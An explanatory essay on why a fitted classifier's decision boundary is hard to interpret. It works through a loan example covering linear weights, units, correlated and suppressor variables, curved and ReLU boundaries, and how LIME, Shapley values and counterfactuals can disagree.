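# Why a learned model's decision boundary is hard to interpret when its variables have no stated meanings

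## What does it mean to explain a fitted model?

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applications into approvals and refusals, and hospitals use them to sort patients by risk. In machine learning, developers choose only the general form of the sorting rule. A fitting procedure then sets the numbers left open in the rule, called parameters, so that the rule agrees as closely as possible with past cases. The fitted model may predict well, yet people, including its developers, may still be unable to say in ordinary terms what distinguishes the cases on one side of its dividing line from those on the other.

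### Scores, thresholds and boundaries

A lender might enter two quantities about each applicant into a model. These input variables are x1, income in tens of thousands, and x2, the number of open credit accounts. Ana earns 30,000 and has one account, so her values are (3, 1). Ben earns the same and has five accounts, so his are (3, 5).

The lender's files also hold old loans, each with the borrower's x1 and x2 and a record of whether the borrower repaid. The fitting procedure goes through these loans many times. Each time, the model uses its current parameters to compute a number for each loan, called its score, and a loss function measures how much the scores disagree with the outcomes. A high score adds a lot to the loss if the borrower defaulted and little if the borrower repaid. The procedure then changes the parameters to reduce the total loss, and stops when further changes barely reduce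 it. After that, the parameters are fixed, and the model uses the same formula to compute Ana's and Ben's scores.

This lender approves an applicant when the score is at least a threshold of 0. Zero is only a convention, since a lender that prefers another threshold can subtract it from every score. For example, in logistic regression, a standard method in credit scoring, the score is the natural logarithm of the odds of repayment, so 0 means even odds. A lender that wants a 90% chance of repayment needs odds of 9 to 1, which is a score of about 2.2. It can subtract 2.2 from every score and still use a threshold of 0.

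The cut-off is a business decision. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) point out in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* that a lender may accept an applicant with a fairly high probability of default if the interest rate is high. Refusing Ben is therefore not the same as predicting that he will default, and part of the reason for a refusal can lie outside the fitted model.

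The decision boundary is the set of cases whose score lies exactly at the threshold. On a plot with x1 across and x2 up, it is the line or curve between the region where the lender approves and the region where it refuses. Ana and Ben both sit on the vertical line x1 = 3. If the lender approves Ana and refuses Ben, and the score varies smoothly, then the score must pass through 0 somewhere between one account and five, so the boundary crosses that line at least once. We can't tell from these two decisions where it crosses, or whether it crosses more than once. With three inputs the boundary is a surface in space, and with three hundred nobody can draw it.

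### Three requests under one word

People who ask for an explanation of such a model want different things. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, found that researchers often called their models interpretable without saying what they meant, and concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas. He divided the proposals into those that address how a model works and those that address what other information it can provide. For the lender, it helps to separate three requests: how the model works as a whole, why it led to a particular decision, and what the pattern it learned implies about the world.

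A regulator might ask how the model works as a whole. One answer is the formula. Lipton's strictest test of such an answer is simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the inputs and parameters and work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. This is easy with two variables but not with many, even if each step is only a multiplication, which is why Lipton denies that any type of model is inherently interpretable.

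Ben has a narrower question. He wants to know why the lender turned him down, which calls for a local explanation, an account of the model's behaviour near one case only. The formula may not give him one. Perhaps he would have got the loan with fewer accounts, a higher income, or a bit of both. All these possibilities follow from the formula, but it doesn't mark any one of them as the reason. Fernández-Loría and colleagues make the general point that a model can be explainable even when its individual decisions are not.

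It is no easier to infer how the whole model behaves from an explanation of one decision. If Ben learns that he would have got the loan with a single account, like Ana, he still knows almost nothing about applicants who earn 60,000. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (2026) gives a similar loan example, in which income can be enough to explain one applicant's decision, whatever the applicant's age, but have little relevance across the model as a whole if outcomes depend on how the variables combine. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) warns that the reasons a lender gives after the fact may differ from what the model computed, and that two such explanations can contradict each other even when they come from the same model.

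The economist in the lender's research department wants to know whether holding many accounts causes people to default. A fitted model contains associations, and these can mislead. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who had asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and more of them survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have taken away the treatment that produced the pattern. Lipton notes a milder version of this problem in credit, where applicants can improve their debt ratio by asking for higher credit limits and spending as before, without becoming more able to repay.

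Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) studied this difference experimentally in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* They compared two methods of dividing credit for a model's output among variables. The first credits only the variables the model uses, while the second also credits variables correlated with those. They fitted a model of mortality to the health records of 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. The second method still credited body mass index because it correlates with the variables in the model.

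Whether that is a fault depends on the question. Using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, Chen and colleagues set each applicant's most important variables, as ranked by each method, to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the first method. In a second experiment, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients but made up the outcome, as the sum of 40 genes out of 1,000 plus noise, so they knew which genes mattered. The second method found more of those genes. The lending result follows almost from arithmetic. In a model that adds up weighted variables, the first method's credit for a variable is its weight times its distance from the average, which is exactly how much the score changes when the variable is set to its average. The result therefore illustrates the distinction more than it tests it. The distinction still holds,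 because Ben needs an account of this lender's model, however odd it may be, while a biologist is interested in the model only as a way to find the genes.

Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, call the two aims model audit and scientific inference, and complain that research on explanation often conflates them. They argue that each part of a traditional scientific model stands for something. Their example predicts Portuguese pupils' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese, and its one weight, 0.77, is the strength of the association between the two. A neural network reduced the squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but it also used all the other recorded attributes, so the improvement may not be due to the type of model alone. The network's weights don't correspond to anything in particular about the pupils. Freiesleben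 and colleagues still think we can learn about the world from such a network by examining the model as a whole instead of interpreting its parts.

### Where the definitions stand

Ten years after Lipton's complaint, the terms are no more settled. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework, identifies three positions in the literature: that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, that explainable models are interpretable but interpretable models are not always explainable, and that "interpretable" and "explainable" mean the same thing.

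To quantify the problem, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer twenty yes-or-no questions about each of 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences of 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, while 11% contained any formal definition of what an explanation was meant to achieve. The 11% figure is uncertain because when the team checked 25 of the model's answers by hand, 12% disagreed with their own, an error rate about as large as the share they were measuring. Error is less likely to explain the gap between 11% and 77%.

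Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who could select several goals. Understanding patterns in data and increasing trust were each selected by 58.8%, and debugging models by 52.9%. Understanding patterns in data is a goal about the world, while debugging concerns the model itself. In addition, 44.1% of respondents said they did not know how to check whether an explanation was good. Moshkovitz and colleagues admit that the sample is small and probably friendly, but the responses show the same mixture of aims that Freiesleben and colleagues object to.

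Research on explanation might not need to start with definitions, since much of deep learning worked before anyone had a theory of it. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress, the accuracy of its predictions, and that explanation has none. That seems right, and it suggests looking for a measure in what people can do with an explanation.

### Four tasks for an explanation

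Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, come to a similar view from another side. For them an explanation is a summary of a complicated function, much as an average is a summary of a dataset, and it is worth having only if it is clear which human question it answers. Methods that rank variables by importance fail this test, they argue: the methods disagree so widely that they cannot all be measuring the same thing. Four tasks cover most of what the regulator, the economist and Ben could want from an explanation:

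1. Predict the model's output on a new case.
2. Say what change would reverse a decision.
3. Judge whether the rule is sensible.
4. Give the affected person a reason they can understand and use.

For prediction, someone who has heard the explanation should be able to use it to work out what the lender will do with an applicant at (6, 5). Running a copy of the program would always give the right answer, but it wouldn't explain anything.

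Explaining how a decision could be reversed requires a counterfactual, a statement of how the case would have had to differ for the decision to change. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan at an income of £30,000 and would have got it at £45,000. A ranking of variables doesn't provide this information. Fernández-Loría and colleagues imagine an applicant who learns that income and loan amount mattered most to the refusal. The applicant still can't tell from the ranking whether changing one of them would be enough, or even whether changing both would. A counterfactual specifies a change that would be enough, but only for that applicant, and Wachter and colleagues state that counterfactuals describe the model and need not reflect reality.

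Judging whether a model's rule is sensible takes knowledge from outside the model. Anyone who knows some medicine will question a rule that treats asthma as protective, but they can do so only because the column is named "asthma".

The last task is to make the explanation useful to the person who receives it. Wachter and colleagues list three things an affected person may want: to understand the decision, to contest it, and to learn what to change next time. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) notes that American credit law also requires lenders to state their reasons for a refusal. A statement can be faithful, meaning that it matches what the model computes, and still be of no use to Ben. For example, Moshkovitz and colleagues mention counterfactuals that would require a person to change their age.

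### Two separate difficulties

Some of these tasks depend on the shape of the boundary. A boundary is straight (a line, a plane or the equivalent in more dimensions) when it comes from a weighted sum of the variables. Any other boundary counts as curved, including one made of flat pieces joined at angles. Other tasks depend on whether the variables mean anything to the person who gets the explanation. Lipton's second test of a transparent model, decomposability, requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. He observes that a model with anonymous inputs fails this test, however simple the rest of the model is.

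Field experience supports treating the meaning of variables as a separate problem. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) describes work with staff who screened reports of child abuse with the help of a model. The model was linear, so its decision boundary was straight, and it had more than 400 input variables, which people had built by hand and described in plain language. Even so, most of the confusion and distrust came from the variables, not from the model or the type of explanation. One variable read "role of child is sibling is FALSE". A variable can therefore have a name that does little to explain it, so dividing variables into named and unnamed is a simplification.

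With that simplification the lender could face four situations:

| | Named variables | Unnamed variables |
|---|---|---|
| Straight boundary | A weighted sum of income and open accounts | A weighted sum of two columns headed V1 and V2 |
| Curved boundary | A rule under which one more account helps some applicants and harms others | A rule under which a higher V2 helps some applicants and harms others |

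Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, draw a similar map for physics. One axis is how far people can follow a model's structure, and the other is how far they can connect the model with what the field already knows. They leave the corner for models that people can connect with existing knowledge but can't follow practically empty, because they argue that scientists have to pick out some part or behaviour of a model before they can attach physical meaning to it. The lender's table has no empty corner, because names can come with the data, before anyone fits a model.

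Moving from the left column to the right changes no numbers. If the lender deletes the headings "income" and "accounts" from its files, Ana and Ben keep their scores and the boundary stays where it was. Moving from the top row to the bottom changes the formula and possibly the decisions. Names can also be missing because nobody ever assigned them. A neural network, for example, computes further quantities between its input and output, in units called hidden units, and nobody has named those quantities.

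## What can be read off a straight decision boundary?

A model with a straight decision boundary computes a score by multiplying each input variable by a fixed weight and adding the results to a constant. If w is the list of weights, x the list of inputs and b the constant, the score is s = w·x + b, where w·x means w1x1 + w2x2 and so on. The boundary is where the score is zero, so its equation is w·x + b = 0.

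Suppose the lender's fitted rule is s = x1 − x2 − 1. Income has a weight of 1, open accounts have a weight of −1, and the constant is −1. Ana, at (3, 1), scores 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the lender approves her. Ben, at (3, 5), scores 3 − 5 − 1 = −3, and the lender refuses him.

### Weights as rates of exchange

The score is 0 everywhere on the boundary, so when x1 rises by one unit, x2 must change by −w1/w2 to keep the score at 0. In the lender's rule this change is +1, so 10,000 more income offsets one more account. This rate is the same at every income and every number of accounts.

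Ben is 3 short, so he can work out that he would get the loan with 30,000 more income or three fewer accounts. A mix would also work, such as 10,000 more income and two fewer accounts.

The boundary determines only the ratios between the weights and the constant. If the lender multiplied all three numbers by ten, Ana would score 10 and Ben −30, and every decision would stay the same.

### Why lenders kept to weighted sums

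In *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring* (2020), Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues wrote that logistic regression was still the standard method in the industry, although more complex methods generally predicted better. Auditors knew how to read it, and banks could do the regular monitoring that regulators require by checking one variable at a time. A bank could also easily show how much each variable contributed to a refusal, because the score is the sum of the variables' effects.

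To compare the two kinds of model, Bücker and colleagues used the records of 10,459 customers who had asked for credit secured on their homes, and built a traditional scorecard with 16 variables. Every applicant starts with 385 points and gains or loses points on each variable. Applicants who use little of their revolving credit gain 8 points, for example, and those who use a lot lose 13. Every 20 additional points double the odds of repayment. The more complex models did only slightly better than the scorecard, and the best of them was itself a form of logistic regression. Bücker and colleagues attributed this to the simple tabular data and their careful preparation of it, and expected complex models to gain more from richer data.

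The card sorts each variable into bands before it adds up the points, so its boundary is straight in the points but not in the original quantities. Strictly speaking, the card is an additive model, which sums a separate curve for each variable.

### Weights depend on units

A weight is easy to misread even when its variable has a familiar name. Income has a weight of 1 in the lender's rule only because the lender counts it in tens of thousands. If the lender counted single units of currency, the weight would be 0.0001 and every decision would stay the same. Someone who compared 0.0001 with the weight of −1 on accounts might conclude that income hardly matters.

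scikit-learn's *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models*, a tutorial from a widely used software library, illustrates the problem with the wages of 534 people surveyed in 1985. The model predicts wages and doesn't sort people into classes, but its weights work in the same way. Not belonging to a union has a weight of −0.117, while a year of work experience has a weight of 0.035. Union membership is either 0 or 1, though, and experience runs from 0 to 55 years. The tutorial's remedy is to multiply each weight by the standard deviation of its variable, a measure of how widely the values spread. On that scale, experience has almost ten times the weight of union membership.

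The model predicts the base-10 logarithm of the wage, so the weight of 0.055 on education means about 13% more pay for each extra year of schooling. The tutorial itself misinterprets the weight as about 5 cents more an hour.

Rescaling by the standard deviation also makes the weight depend on the sample. If all the lender's applicants earned roughly the same, income would get a small rescaled weight, even though the lender's rule and Ben's options hadn't changed. The rescaled weight describes how much income separates these applicants rather than how much income Ben needs.

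### Equal weights, unequal probabilities

The score in logistic regression is the logarithm of the odds, so adding to the score multiplies the odds. A one-unit rise in a variable with weight w multiplies the odds by e^w, where e is about 2.718. But most people think in probabilities, and multiplying the odds by the same factor changes a probability by an amount that depends on its starting value.

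*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two invented customers. Alice has a risk of 0.10, Bob has a risk of 0.25, and the model labels anyone at 0.5 or above as high-risk. Both learn that one variable has a weight of 1.61, so a one-unit increase multiplies the odds by 5, and they want to know how that increase would affect their own results.

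- Alice's odds are 0.10/0.90, or about 0.111. Multiplied by 5 they become 0.556, which is a probability of 0.556/1.556, or about 0.36.
- Bob's odds are 0.25/0.75, or about 0.333. Multiplied by 5 they become 1.667, which is a probability of 1.667/2.667, or about 0.63.

Alice's risk goes up by 0.26 and Bob's by 0.38, and only Bob becomes high-risk. The difficulty comes from converting scores to probabilities, not from the boundary. Alice's score starts at −2.20 and Bob's at −1.10. Adding 1.61 to each takes Bob past 0 and leaves Alice below it, which anyone who knows the scores can check by addition.

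To test whether people can do the conversion, Dervovic and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 101 AI researchers and practitioners at their own firm, JP Morgan, and analysed the answers of 36. Participants saw six scenarios each. Every scenario gave the weights of two small two-variable models, an input, each model's output and a change to one of the input variables. They had to say whether each output would rise or fall, then choose by how much from four options or answer "don't know".

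The two models were a logistic regression and a linearised version of it, in which three straight pieces replace the S-shaped curve that turns scores into probabilities. In the linearised version of Alice and Bob's model, one more unit adds about 0.31 to anyone's risk, up to a maximum of 1.

Participants were slightly more accurate about the direction of the change with the linearised model than with the logistic model (95% confidence interval for the difference 3 to 16 percentage points, p = 0.0024). The difference was larger for the size of the change (95% confidence interval 23 to 50 points, p = 0.0000027). Most answers about size were correct with the linearised model, whereas with the logistic model only a few were correct and the most common answer was "don't know". Even so, most participants found neither model easier to use.

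The result is striking for specialists, but nobody had told them that one of the models was a logistic regression. They had to guess the curve from three practice scenarios, and someone who knew the formula and had a calculator would presumably have done better. The study is therefore better evidence about publishing weights without instructions than about what experts can work out. Dervovic and colleagues also acknowledge a drawback of their alternative, which turns risks below about 7% into 0% and risks above about 93% into 100%. It doesn't move the decision boundary when the threshold is 0.5, because both versions give exactly 0.5 when the score is 0.

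### Variables that carry the same information

Suppose the lender adds a third variable, x3, the number of monthly repayments an applicant makes, and that x3 happens to equal the number of accounts in all the old loans. The rule can then keep its weight of −1 on accounts and have a weight of 0 on repayments, have −0.5 on each, or have +4 on accounts and −5 on repayments. Ana scores 1 and Ben −3 under all three versions, although the +4 in the last one makes having more accounts look like an advantage.

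The data don't determine which version is right. *Regression Adjustment for Ratios of Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2026) includes a short proof of this for least squares, the fitting method that minimises the squared errors. The error of any set of weights equals the smallest possible error plus a term that measures how far its predictions are from those of a best set. That term is zero for every set that reaches the smallest error, so all such sets make the same prediction for each case in the data.

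The agreement need not extend to new cases. Imagine an applicant who earns 30,000 and has three accounts but makes only two repayments, because one account is unused. The first version of the rule gives a score of −1 and the last gives 4, so one leads to a refusal and the other to an approval.

Variables in real data are usually correlated but not identical, which makes the weights unstable. In a scikit-learn tutorial on wage data, age has a negative weight, although wages rise with age when the two are plotted alone. The tutorial refits the model 25 times on different parts of the data. When experience has a positive weight, age has a negative one, and vice versa. A penalty on large weights makes both weights positive, and another kind of penalty removes one of the two variables.

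scikit-learn attributes the instability to the correlation between age and experience. The figures it prints suggest something more specific. In all five of the records on display, age equals years of education plus years of experience plus six, and the averages for the whole survey fit the same sum almost exactly. A weight is supposed to give the effect of one variable while the others stay fixed, but hardly anyone in this survey could be a year older with the same education and the same experience.

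*On relationship between regression models and interpretation of multiple regression coefficients* (2012) explains that when two variables are correlated, the weight on one measures the association between the outcome and the part of that variable that a straight-line relation with the other doesn't account for. The paper adds that this doesn't divide the credit between the two variables, and that no method can when they are correlated.

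The effect is large in the scorecard that Bücker and colleagues built, which includes an outside estimate of each applicant's risk. In the worst band for that estimate, 78% of applicants fell seriously behind on their payments, against 19% in the best band. The odds of avoiding this were about 15 times as high in the best band. Yet the two bands are only 25 points apart on the card, enough to multiply the odds by about 2.4. The card's average predictions match the actual rates in both bands, so the rest of the difference must come from the other variables, on which applicants in the best band also tend to score higher. A customer who looked only at the points for this variable would badly underestimate how well it predicts risk.

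### Variables that cancel noise

A variable can also have a large weight even if it is unrelated to the outcome. Suppose repayment depends on an applicant's usual income, but the form asks about a single month. A seasonal worker may earn more or less than usual that month, so reported income = usual income + seasonal swing. If another column contains the swing, the model can recover usual income by giving reported income a weight of 1 and the swing a weight of −1, even though the swing is unrelated to repayment.

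Suppose two applicants both usually earn 30,000. One applies in a good season and reports 50,000, with a swing of 20,000. The other applies in a bad season and reports 20,000, with a swing of −10,000. Subtracting the swing from reported income gives 30,000 for both. If swings are unrelated to usual income, the swing alone doesn't help predict who will repay. The model still needs it, and its weight of −1 is as large in magnitude as the weight on income. A regulator might read the −1 as a penalty on seasonal workers, but it only removes the season's effect from their reported income.

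The example adapts one from *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013). In their example, one sensor picks up a brain signal mixed with the heartbeat, and a second picks up only the heartbeat. Statisticians call a variable like the second sensor a suppressor.

A suppressor can even get more weight than the variable that differs between the classes. In another of their examples, the two classes differ on the first variable and not on the second, but the best straight boundary gives the second twice the weight of the first. The first variable correlates with the class at 0.83, the second at 0.04 and the weighted sum at 0.92. The factor of two follows from a formula in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024). The second weight divided by the first equals minus the correlation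 between the noise in the two variables, times the first variable's noise level divided by the second's. Here the correlation is about −0.77 and the noise in the first variable is about 2.6 times as large as in the second, which gives 2. If the noise were uncorrelated, the second variable would get no weight.

The 2024 paper also gives a medical example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Because normal blood pressure depends on age, a model may still need age to correct the blood pressure reading. A large weight on a protected characteristic such as age therefore does not prove that the model treats old age itself as a sign of disease.

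The 2013 paper's correction is to replace each weight with the covariance between its variable and the score, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. In the lending example, the seasonal swing then has a covariance of 0, because the score tracks true income, which is unrelated to the swing. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same result for a similar two-variable problem, where other common measures still assign importance to the suppressor. Brain researchers still use the correction, for example in *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*.

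But the corrected numbers only help with the economist's question about the world. Ben asked about the lender's rule, and nobody can compute its scores from the corrected numbers. If a clerk entered a swing of 20,000 by mistake, the applicant's score would fall by 2, but someone relying on the corrected value of 0 would expect no change.

Such cases show that a large weight should not be taken as evidence that the variable is related to the outcome. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes more broadly that they refute the widespread belief that linear models are easy to interpret. That goes a little too far, because the formula still fully describes how the model computes a score.

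### What people do with visible weights

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments, with 3,800 members of the public, on whether people benefit from seeing a model's weights. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. The model had either two variables or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden. The predictions were identical for almost all the apartments, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

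In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. Those who saw the two-variable model with its weights, $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, guessed its predictions best. Those who saw all eight weights did worse than even the people who saw no weights. The eight-variable model had a negative weight on the total number of rooms, which compensated for its overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that some participants thought this weight was a mistake.

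Seeing the model's weights didn't help people notice its errors. The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model greatly overpriced because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. In both experiments, participants who could see the weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't.

The difference disappeared in the third experiment, where people estimated every price before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants also saw a warning that the combination of rooms was unusual. Seeing the weights again made people less likely to correct the model if they had no warning. People who saw the warning corrected the model more, and seeing the weights no longer made a significant difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude that the extra numbers probably distracted people from the apartment.

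The participants were laypeople estimating prices with one model, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that experts, or people working with classifiers, might behave differently. The researchers themselves had used the weights to find a weakness, designing the strange apartment after seeing how much a bathroom added to the model's price estimate. Weights seem much more useful to someone already looking for cases where a rule goes wrong than to someone estimating a price.

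### The four tasks on a straight boundary

A straight boundary is most useful for predicting the model's decisions, and this doesn't require the variables' names. An applicant at (6, 5) scores 6 − 5 − 1 = 0, just enough for approval, even if the columns are headed V1 and V2. Prediction becomes difficult when there are many variables, and eight visible weights were already too many for the participants in the apartment experiments.

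A straight boundary also makes it easy to calculate how to reverse a decision. Ben is 3 short and, given the weights, he could make this up by raising V1 by 3 or lowering V2 by 3. Without names, though, he doesn't know what either change would involve. V1 could be his income, which he might be able to increase, or his age in decades. Even with names, he needs to know which variables move together, because it may be impossible to change one while the others stay fixed.

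As with the asthma rule, the regulator can't judge whether the lender's rule is sensible without knowing the variables' names. If V2 is the number of open accounts, its minus sign makes sense to most people. If V2 is a seasonal swing, the regulator must also know how it relates to reported income, which may not be clear from the column heading alone.

The reason the lender gives Ben depends most on the variables' names. "You have too many open accounts for your income" is a fair statement of the rule, and Ben can check it against his own records. If the headings were deleted, the lender could tell him only that his V2 is too high for his V1. That would describe the model just as accurately, but Ben could neither dispute it nor act on it.

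## What is lost when the boundary curves?

A straight boundary gives every extra account the same effect, but a lender's records may suggest that the effect should vary. An applicant with one account has shown little about how they handle credit, while an applicant with five may have borrowed too much. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* gives an example of a notice sent with credit scores, which warns that having fewer than five open accounts can make a person look riskier.

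Suppose the lender refits its model to allow for this and gets s = x1 − (x2 − 3)². Income still has a weight of 1, but the number of accounts now has a penalty instead of a weight, equal to the square of its distance from three. Ana, with one account, and Ben, with five, each score 3 − 4 = −1, and the lender now refuses them both.

The table covers applicants who earn 30,000. The slope is the rate at which the score changes as x2 rises from its current value. For this rule, the slope is −2(x2 − 3).

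| Open accounts | Score | Decision | Slope in x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Ana) | −1 | Refuse | +4 |
| 2 | 2 | Approve | +2 |
| 3 | 3 | Approve | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | Approve | −2 |
| 5 (Ben) | −1 | Refuse | −4 |

Ana would get the loan with one more account and Ben with one fewer, because the boundary, x1 = (x2 − 3)², crosses the line x1 = 3 twice, just above one account and just below five. The change in income that offsets one more account is no longer constant, but depends on how many accounts the applicant already has.

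A slope is also a less reliable guide than a weight. Ana's slope is +4, but her next account would add only 3, because the curve flattens over that step. If she treated +4 as a weight and opened four accounts, she would be at the same point as Ben, and the lender would refuse her again.

Ana's and Ben's slopes average to 0, and so do the five slopes in the table. A regulator who saw only the average would conclude that accounts don't matter, although at this income they alone determine who gets a loan. The average size of the slopes, ignoring their signs, is 2.4, which shows that accounts matter but not in which direction.

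### When one variable's effect depends on another

Under the lender's curved rule, the effect of another account depends on how many accounts the applicant already has, but not on income. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one variable depends on the value of another, so this rule has no interaction between accounts and income.

Under the rule s = (x1 − 4)(x2 − 3), where x1 is income in tens of thousands and x2 is the number of accounts, the effect of an extra account depends on income. For someone who earns 30,000, the first bracket is −1, so each extra account lowers the score by 1. At an income of 50,000, the bracket is +1 and each extra account raises the score by 1. A single curve can't show the effect of accounts under this rule, because each income needs its own line.

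A chart can still show one interaction between two variables. But 23 variables form 253 pairs, and an interaction can involve three or more variables.

### Curves made of flat pieces

Neural networks usually have no squares in their formulas. In a common design, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, passes the result on if it is positive and otherwise passes on 0. Engineers call this a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and write it as max(0, z). A few such units can imitate the lender's curve:

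s = x1 + 3·x2 − 7 − 2·max(0, x2 − 2) − 2·max(0, x2 − 3) − 2·max(0, x2 − 4)

Up to two accounts, the last three terms are 0 and each account adds 3 to the score. The third account adds only 1, because the first of these terms subtracts 2. The fourth lowers the score by 1, and each account after that lowers it by 3. Ana scores 3 + 3 − 7 = −1, and Ben scores 3 + 15 − 7 − 6 − 4 − 2 = −1.

This formula gives everyone with one to five accounts the same score as the curve does, and its boundary is a chain of straight segments. But Ana's slope is now +3 instead of +4. In that range, the two rules differ only at fractions of an account, which nobody can have, and the slope depends on the scores at those fractions.

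In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) note that every ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and that a large enough network can reproduce any such function exactly. With two input variables, each unit in a single layer bends the surface along one line. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, so ten units produce at most 56 pieces. Further layers can bend each region again, so the maximum rises quickly with depth. A trained network may use far fewer pieces than the maximum, since some of its units may bend the surface where there are no applicants.

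Inside one piece, the model is a weighted sum of the inputs, and everything that holds for straight boundaries holds there too, but Ana can't tell from the weights where her piece ends. The score is a weighted sum of the hidden units everywhere, so the boundary is in a sense straight when described in terms of those units, but nobody has named them.

### Three explanations of Ana's refusal

Since no single set of weights fits everyone, many methods explain one case at a time. Three common methods each give a different answer about Ana's accounts.

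Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced a method called LIME, which fits a straight-line model around the case. It works in four steps:

1. Make variants of the case by changing its inputs.
2. Run the model on each variant and record the output.
3. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the case, by the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood.
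4. Fit a weighted sum of a few variables to the recorded outputs, so that close variants count most, and report its weights.

Variants of Ana with her own income and zero, one and two accounts score −6, −1 and 2. The best-fitting straight line for these scores rises by 4 per account, so LIME gives +4, the same as the slope.

The answer depends on the width of the neighbourhood. If it is wide enough to count everyone with zero to five accounts equally, the scores are −6, −1, 2, 3, 2 and −1, and the best-fitting line rises by only 1 per account. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful straight line when a model curves strongly near the case. They suggest measuring how badly the line fits the variants and telling the user.

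These errors may affect some groups more than others. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) argues that LIME's explanations are less faithful for minority groups whose cases lie near strongly curved parts of the boundary, for instance where several credit risks combine.

Another method, SHAP, uses Shapley values from game theory. It compares Ana's score with the average score in a reference population and divides the difference among the variables. A variable's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that variable is added to the ones already known, taken over all the orders in which the variables could be added (Schwartz, Wang and Fang, 2025, *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*).

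Let the reference population be Ana and Ben. Before we know anything about the applicant, the expected score is their average, −1. If we then fix accounts at one, the expected score is still −1, because both earn 30,000. If we fix income first, the expected score is again −1, and fixing accounts afterwards leaves it there. The value for accounts is the average over the two orders:

½[(−1) − (−1)] + ½[(−1) − (−1)] = 0

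The value for income is also 0. The answer changes with a different reference. If the reference is an applicant who earns 30,000 and has three accounts, the value for Ana's accounts is −4.

The third method is to search for a counterfactual, the smallest change that would reverse the decision. One more account would raise Ana's score to 2, and she would get the loan. An extra 10,000 of income would also be enough, since it would raise her score to exactly 0. Which change is smaller depends on how the lender compares accounts with money. If the lender assumes that Ana can open an account more easily than she can get a raise, the counterfactual is one more account.

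| Method | Result for Ana's accounts | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|
| LIME, narrow neighbourhood | +4 | How fast does the score change close to Ana? |
| Shapley values, with Ana and Ben as reference | 0 | How far does her number of accounts move her score from the average? |
| Counterfactual | One more account | What would get her the loan? |

All three results are correct. Ana's score equals the average, so there is no difference to divide and 0 is the right share. Someone would be misled only if they took the 0 to mean that opening an account wouldn't change her score.

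### How often the methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all said that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, but most expected the methods to agree on which variables ranked highest and on whether each one counted for or against the prediction.

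Ana's case suggests that a slope and a Shapley value need not even rank the variables in the same order, because they measure different things.

Krishna and colleagues measured how far six explanation methods agree. Their tabular data included the German Credit dataset, which has 20 variables on 1,000 loan applicants, and COMPAS, which has seven variables on 4,937 criminal defendants. They compared which variables each method ranked highest, in what order and with what signs. For a neural network trained on COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the variables in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on the credit data, which Krishna and colleagues attribute to its larger number of variables.

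The plain slope agreed closely with SmoothGrad, which averages slopes over nearby cases. It disagreed strongly with two methods that multiply slopes by the size of the inputs, or by their distance from a baseline, though those two agreed with each other. We should expect this pattern if some methods measure how sensitive the score is to a variable and others measure how much the variable has contributed to the score.

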